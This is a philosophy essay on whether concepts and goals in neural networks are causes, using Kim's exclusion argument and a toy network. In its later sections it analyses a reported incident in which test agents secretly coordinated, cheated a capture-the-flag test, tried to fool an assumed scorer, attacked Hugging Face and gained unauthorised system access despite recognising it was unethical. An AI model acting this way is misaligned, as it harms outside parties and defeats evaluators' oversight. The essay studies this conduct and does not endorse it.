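Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference from "it was trained to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the *redescription fallacy*. The inference leaves out the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They credit Grzankowski, Downes and Forber with a related discussion that compares training to natural selection. Natural selection favored animals that left more offspring, but it does not follow that reproducing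 is all animals do. In their earlier paper, Millière and Buckner also say that a redescription cannot settle a dispute about causal mechanisms.

Millière and Buckner illustrate a better method with grammatical number. A probe might detect in a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural even if the model does not use this information, in which case they call it *epiphenomenal*. So the researcher also erases the information and checks whether the model starts to choose verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which this happened.

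In this sense, some of a network's information is epiphenomenal and some is not, and an experiment can tell which is which. In Kim's sense, every state distinct from its realizer would be epiphenomenal, including the grammatical number that Lasri and colleagues erased and the grammatical number that a human speaker has in mind. People may feel that the argument is stronger against networks largely because they confuse these two senses. Looking at pages of arithmetic makes people doubt that the network contains any concept. That doubt is reasonable, and researchers can investigate it, but it gives no extra support to the exclusion principle, which would deny the concept any effects even after researchers had found it.

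## What would be lost if explanations by concepts and goals were not causal?

If the exclusion argument is sound, the activations cause a chatbot's refusal and the concept of harm causes nothing. People now use concepts and goals to predict what a chatbot will do with the next request, change it if it behaves badly and decide who is to blame for any damage. They would still want to do all of this, but whether concepts and goals could help would depend on whether each task requires a cause or only a reliable sign of one.

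### Can one output have two explanations?

Before Kim wrote about competing causes, he defended the principle that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jennie, whose heart beats faster when a bear approaches. A release of hormones that starts in her amygdala, a region of the brain, explains this completely. "Because she was afraid of the bear" looks like a second explanation, and if it is independent, Kim's principle rules it out.

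Kim had two reasons for the principle. One was parsimony: a single complete explanation is enough, so we should not add others. The other was *explanatory realism*, the view that an explanation reports a real relation in the world, such as one event causing another. If an event has only one sufficient cause, there is only one such relation to report. As Beakley notes, Kim made an exception for people who regard explanations as mere fictions or tools.

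The word "independent" seems to protect explanations by concepts. In the toy network, whether C is present depends on *a* and *b*, so "because C was present" is not an independent explanation, and the explanatory principle allows it. The causal principle still excludes C as a cause, even though C depends on the activations. The encyclopedia raises the question of why dependence should exempt an explanation but not a cause. Under explanatory realism, the exemption also protects less than it seems to, because if C is not a cause, there is no causal relation for "because C was present" to describe.

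Kim kept both explanations by counting them as one, on the grounds that they describe the same causal relation. Ausonio Marras objected that this makes explanations too easy to equate. "The earthquake caused the collapse" and "the event that caused the collapse caused the collapse" describe the same relation, but only the first explains anything. In the toy network, "the output was 1 because of whatever made it 1" is true, but it is no substitute for "because *a* was 2 and *b* was 1".

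Others deny that explanations compete. Arnadottir and Crane point out that we can describe the same rose as red, as a red flower or as apple-colored, and they see no more difficulty in describing the same causal relation in terms of physics, neuroscience or psychology. According to the encyclopedia, this assumes that parsimony does not apply to explanations, and mental explanations may become optional if a physical one is already complete.

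The worry about parsimony seems weak. Parsimony is a good reason not to believe in extra things, but C is only a condition on *a* and *b*, so mentioning it adds nothing to the network. And someone who can calculate the output without an explanation that mentions C may still need that explanation to know which other patterns would have produced the same output.

### Explaining without causing

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit keep high-level explanations while granting that low-level properties do all the causing. They call a property causally efficacious if it produces the effect. Another property *programs* for the effect if its presence ensures that some efficacious property is there to produce it. In their example, water in a sealed flask boils and the glass cracks. A particular group of fast molecules broke the glass, and the temperature programmed for the cracking because water that hot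 was practically certain to contain molecules fast enough to do it. Mentioning the temperature also tells us that other molecules would have cracked the glass if these had missed, which we can't learn from the path of these molecules alone.

In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer brings about the effect and every other possible realizer would have done so too. With *d* on, C programs for y = 1, because all six of its realizers give y = 1. Without the second ReLU term, C no longer programs for y = 1, but it still programs for an output of at least 1.

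On Pettit's definitions, a difference-maker must program for the effect, and its absence must program for the effect's absence. The condition a + b ≥ 3 meets only the first requirement. It holds at (2, 1), and all three of its realizers give y = 1, so it programs for the output. But it is not a difference-maker, because at (1, 1) the condition is false and y is still 1.

Pettit thinks programming gives a simpler answer to Kim than List and Menzies' difference-making does. He concedes Kim's main claim about what does the causing, so his answer would hold even if the exclusion argument were sound. On his account, "It refused because it took the request to be harmful" would mean that taking the request to be harmful guaranteed that one pattern of activations or another would produce a refusal.

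A critic can say that this is still epiphenomenalism, since C produces nothing, and that is correct if only production counts as causing. But program explanation distinguishes C from other things that produce nothing. The monitoring unit *m*, which copies C and has no outgoing connections, doesn't program for the output, because a researcher can set *m* to 1 at the pattern (0, 0) and *y* will be 0, which can't be done with C.

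Bliss and Fernandez argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that the program explanation framework works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones, so it covers only some of the explanations it was meant to protect. Philosophers often use "higher-level" for a property of a whole as opposed to its parts, and "higher-order" for the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. On that usage, the temperature of the water is higher-level, while a concept of harm defined by its typical causes and effects is higher-order. Such a concept also faces Block's worry about states defined by the behavior they produce.

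### Predicting what a network will do

We can predict an output from a variable that doesn't cause it. An engineer who watches only the monitoring unit *m* can predict the toy network's output on all nine patterns with *d* on, although *m* has no effects. So even if exclusion made C epiphenomenal, we could still use C to predict outputs.

C is a safer sign than *m*, though. If a fault sets *m* to 0 while the pattern is (2, 1), the engineer will wrongly predict an output of 0. No fault can separate C from the pattern in this way. Both signs fail if someone deletes the second ReLU term, because their accuracy depends on the later weights. A forecaster needs to know which changes would break the link between the sign and the output, and those changes can be the same whether or not the sign is a cause.

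### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Explanations by goals raise the same question, and in one case the stakes were high. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, studied the agents' actions and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

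In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and soon had a method for working out the correct flags without using the weakness. Greenblatt (2026) says in a short summary that this took them less than four hours.

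The agents believed that a scorer would read the record of what they had done and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it instead of simply submitting the flags. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags they had. An observer who knew only how OpenAI scored the test would have predicted that the agents would submit the flags and stop. To predict what they did, the observer would have needed to know what the agents believed.

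They then turned to Hugging Face, perhaps to steal answer keys (other people's or agents' solutions to the tasks) or perhaps to learn how the scorer worked. The table shows where these two explanations lead to different expectations.

| Situation | If the agent mainly wants answers | If the agent mainly wants to understand the scorer | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already has the correct flag | It has little reason to search further | It keeps searching, because it expects the scorer to reject the flag | Agents worked for days after they had a way to get the flags |
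| It believes its task is impossible | A stolen solution would be useless | It still needs a way to get past the scorer | Many agents were very confident that their tasks were impossible |
| It finds nothing about the scorer | It keeps looking for solutions | It loses interest | Activity fell, but many agents' runs had also ended at about the same time |

The evidence in the first two rows favors the scorer. The last row is weak evidence because the investigators believe something outside the agents' control ended many runs, so the agents may not have lost interest. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer.

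They also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 showed both, so these labels don't show which goal mattered more. The classifiers also picked a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

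If 16 of the 60 belonged in the other group, and there were no mistakes in the other direction, the ranking would reverse. That many errors is possible, because the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. They also say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want to see other agents' attempts to learn about the scorer. The classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading.

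If an agent had both goals, asking which one it acted on is like Davidson's question about the student who wants to impress the teacher but asks a question only out of curiosity. An exclusionist would ask instead which activations led to the attack. Either way, the best evidence would come from running the agents again under altered conditions. If the site held no solutions, agents that wanted answers should leave it alone, while agents interested in the scorer should still attack it. If the agents already had the scorer's code, those that wanted answers should still attack the site, while those interested in the scorer should leave it alone. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

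### Is a goal only a summary of behavior?

Someone who accepts the exclusion argument can still object to predicting behavior from goals. If a goal causes nothing, then "the agents wanted to understand the scorer" only summarizes what they did in July. A summary of past behavior gives no reason to expect the same behavior in new conditions, whereas a cause would, because the same cause should have the same effect.

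Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a distinction that makes the objection more precise. An explanation is *behaviorally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. They compare a model known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle. A good track record is a reason to trust an oracle, but we can't learn from it how the oracle arrives at its answers.

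In the toy network, two summaries of the same record can disagree about a new case. Suppose an observer has seen the outputs for all nine patterns with *d* on. Two rules fit these data equally well. The first is that the output is 1 exactly when a + b is at least 2. The second adds the condition that neither unit is above 2. If a new input produces the pattern (3, 0), the first rule predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0.

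The weights do favor one. Write *s* for a + b. Whenever *s* is at least 2,

t = (s − 1) − (s − 2) = 1

so the output is 1 however large the units become. The weights also reveal a case where C fails. If a new input gives a = 1 and b = 0.5, then *s* is 1.5, *t* is 0.5 and the output is 0.5. C is absent, and someone who relied on the old record would have predicted 0.

This answers part of the objection. We can expect C to work at (3, 0) because the later weights treat every pattern with a sum of at least 2 alike, and this remains true if C is not itself a cause. An exclusionist can therefore accept the calculation and everything it implies about new inputs. So a non-causal explanation can be more than a summary, provided somebody has checked how its realizers produce the effect.

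Nobody has done that for the agents' goals. The investigators had the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence than actions alone, but they had no account of the activations behind it. The objection is a fair warning here, because the conclusion about July does not show what the same model would do in a different test. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

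Calling the goal a cause would not solve this problem. If an agent became interested in the scorer because its task was impossible, that interest could have caused the attack and still be absent when the same model gets a solvable task. We need to know what produces the goal and how widely it occurs, which is a separate question from whether it has effects of its own.

### Choosing what to change

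To change a network's behavior, someone needs to know more than what predicts it. Overwriting the monitoring unit *m* doesn't change the output, no matter how well *m* predicts it. When *d* is on, removing C always brings the output to 0. Removing C requires changing *a* or *b*, so anyone who follows the advice "remove C" always changes the activations that cause the output. An exclusionist can follow this advice without believing that C causes anything.

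A high-level state can program for an output without giving an engineer a way to stop it. The condition a + b ≥ 3 programs for y = 1, so it is a good basis for predicting that the output will be 1. But if an engineer makes the condition false by moving from (2, 1) to (1, 1), *y* is still 1. To stop a behavior by removing a high-level state, the engineer needs the state's absence to guarantee the behavior's absence, which is Pettit's extra requirement for a difference-maker. This requirement concerns what would happen under different activations, and it holds or fails whether or not the state is efficacious.

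The two explanations of the Hugging Face attack imply different changes. If the agents wanted answers, removing solutions from places they can reach should help. If they wanted to get past the scorer, removing the impossible tasks would help more, since the investigators think those tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Justifying either change requires only a correct prediction of what the agents would do afterwards, without treating the goal as a cause.

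Changing the training is harder, because a goal can be accurately described without anyone knowing where it came from. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether a developer's planned fixes would address its source. The agents' reasons were also mixed. The classifiers identified 21 of the 100 as wanting to help their peers and 25 as having taken an assignment from another agent. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this. Training that removed only the interest in the scorer could leave the tendency to cooperate in place, and the next group of agents might pursue some other project together.

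### Assigning responsibility

The strongest case for needing real mental causes comes from responsibility. The encyclopedia attributes to Kim an argument that starts from the principle that people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. Someone in chains, for example, is not to blame for failing to help a person who has fallen. Acting requires that one's mental states cause one's movements, so if mental states cause nothing, no one can act, and everyone is like the person in chains.

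The comparison leaves out a difference. A person in chains would stay still whatever she decided. If a person without chains had decided to help, her brain would have been in a different state, and her body would have moved. Kim's argument does not remove this difference, because the difference is about what would have happened. Whether it is enough for blame depends on whether being able to act requires that the decision *produce* the movement or only that the movement depend on the decision. Kim thought dependence was not enough. Someone who agrees with him and also accepts the exclusion argument has to either give up responsibility or, like Kim, identify decisions with brain states.

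Before asking Kim's question about AI agents, we can ask whether recognizing that an act is wrong affects what they do. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and more than 90 percent of the 533 that were already using the message board joined anyway. If they would have behaved the same way without recognizing that it was wrong, the recognition made no difference in these runs. Researchers could test this in a model they can access, for example by comparing agents that do and do not recognize the attack as wrong. The result matters to anyone who thinks blame requires the capacity to be moved by moral reasons, even if the exclusion argument fails.

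The company's responsibility depends less on the agents' goals, because foreseeing harm is a kind of prediction and requires only a reliable sign of the harm, even if that sign is not a cause. To judge whether OpenAI should have expected trouble, we can ask what its staff knew. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent gained administrator access to an internal system on June 26, that OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated, and that it approved new experiments on July 7.

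Nobody can use the exclusion argument to move blame from the agents to the staff, because the argument applies equally to the staff's decision to restart the experiments.
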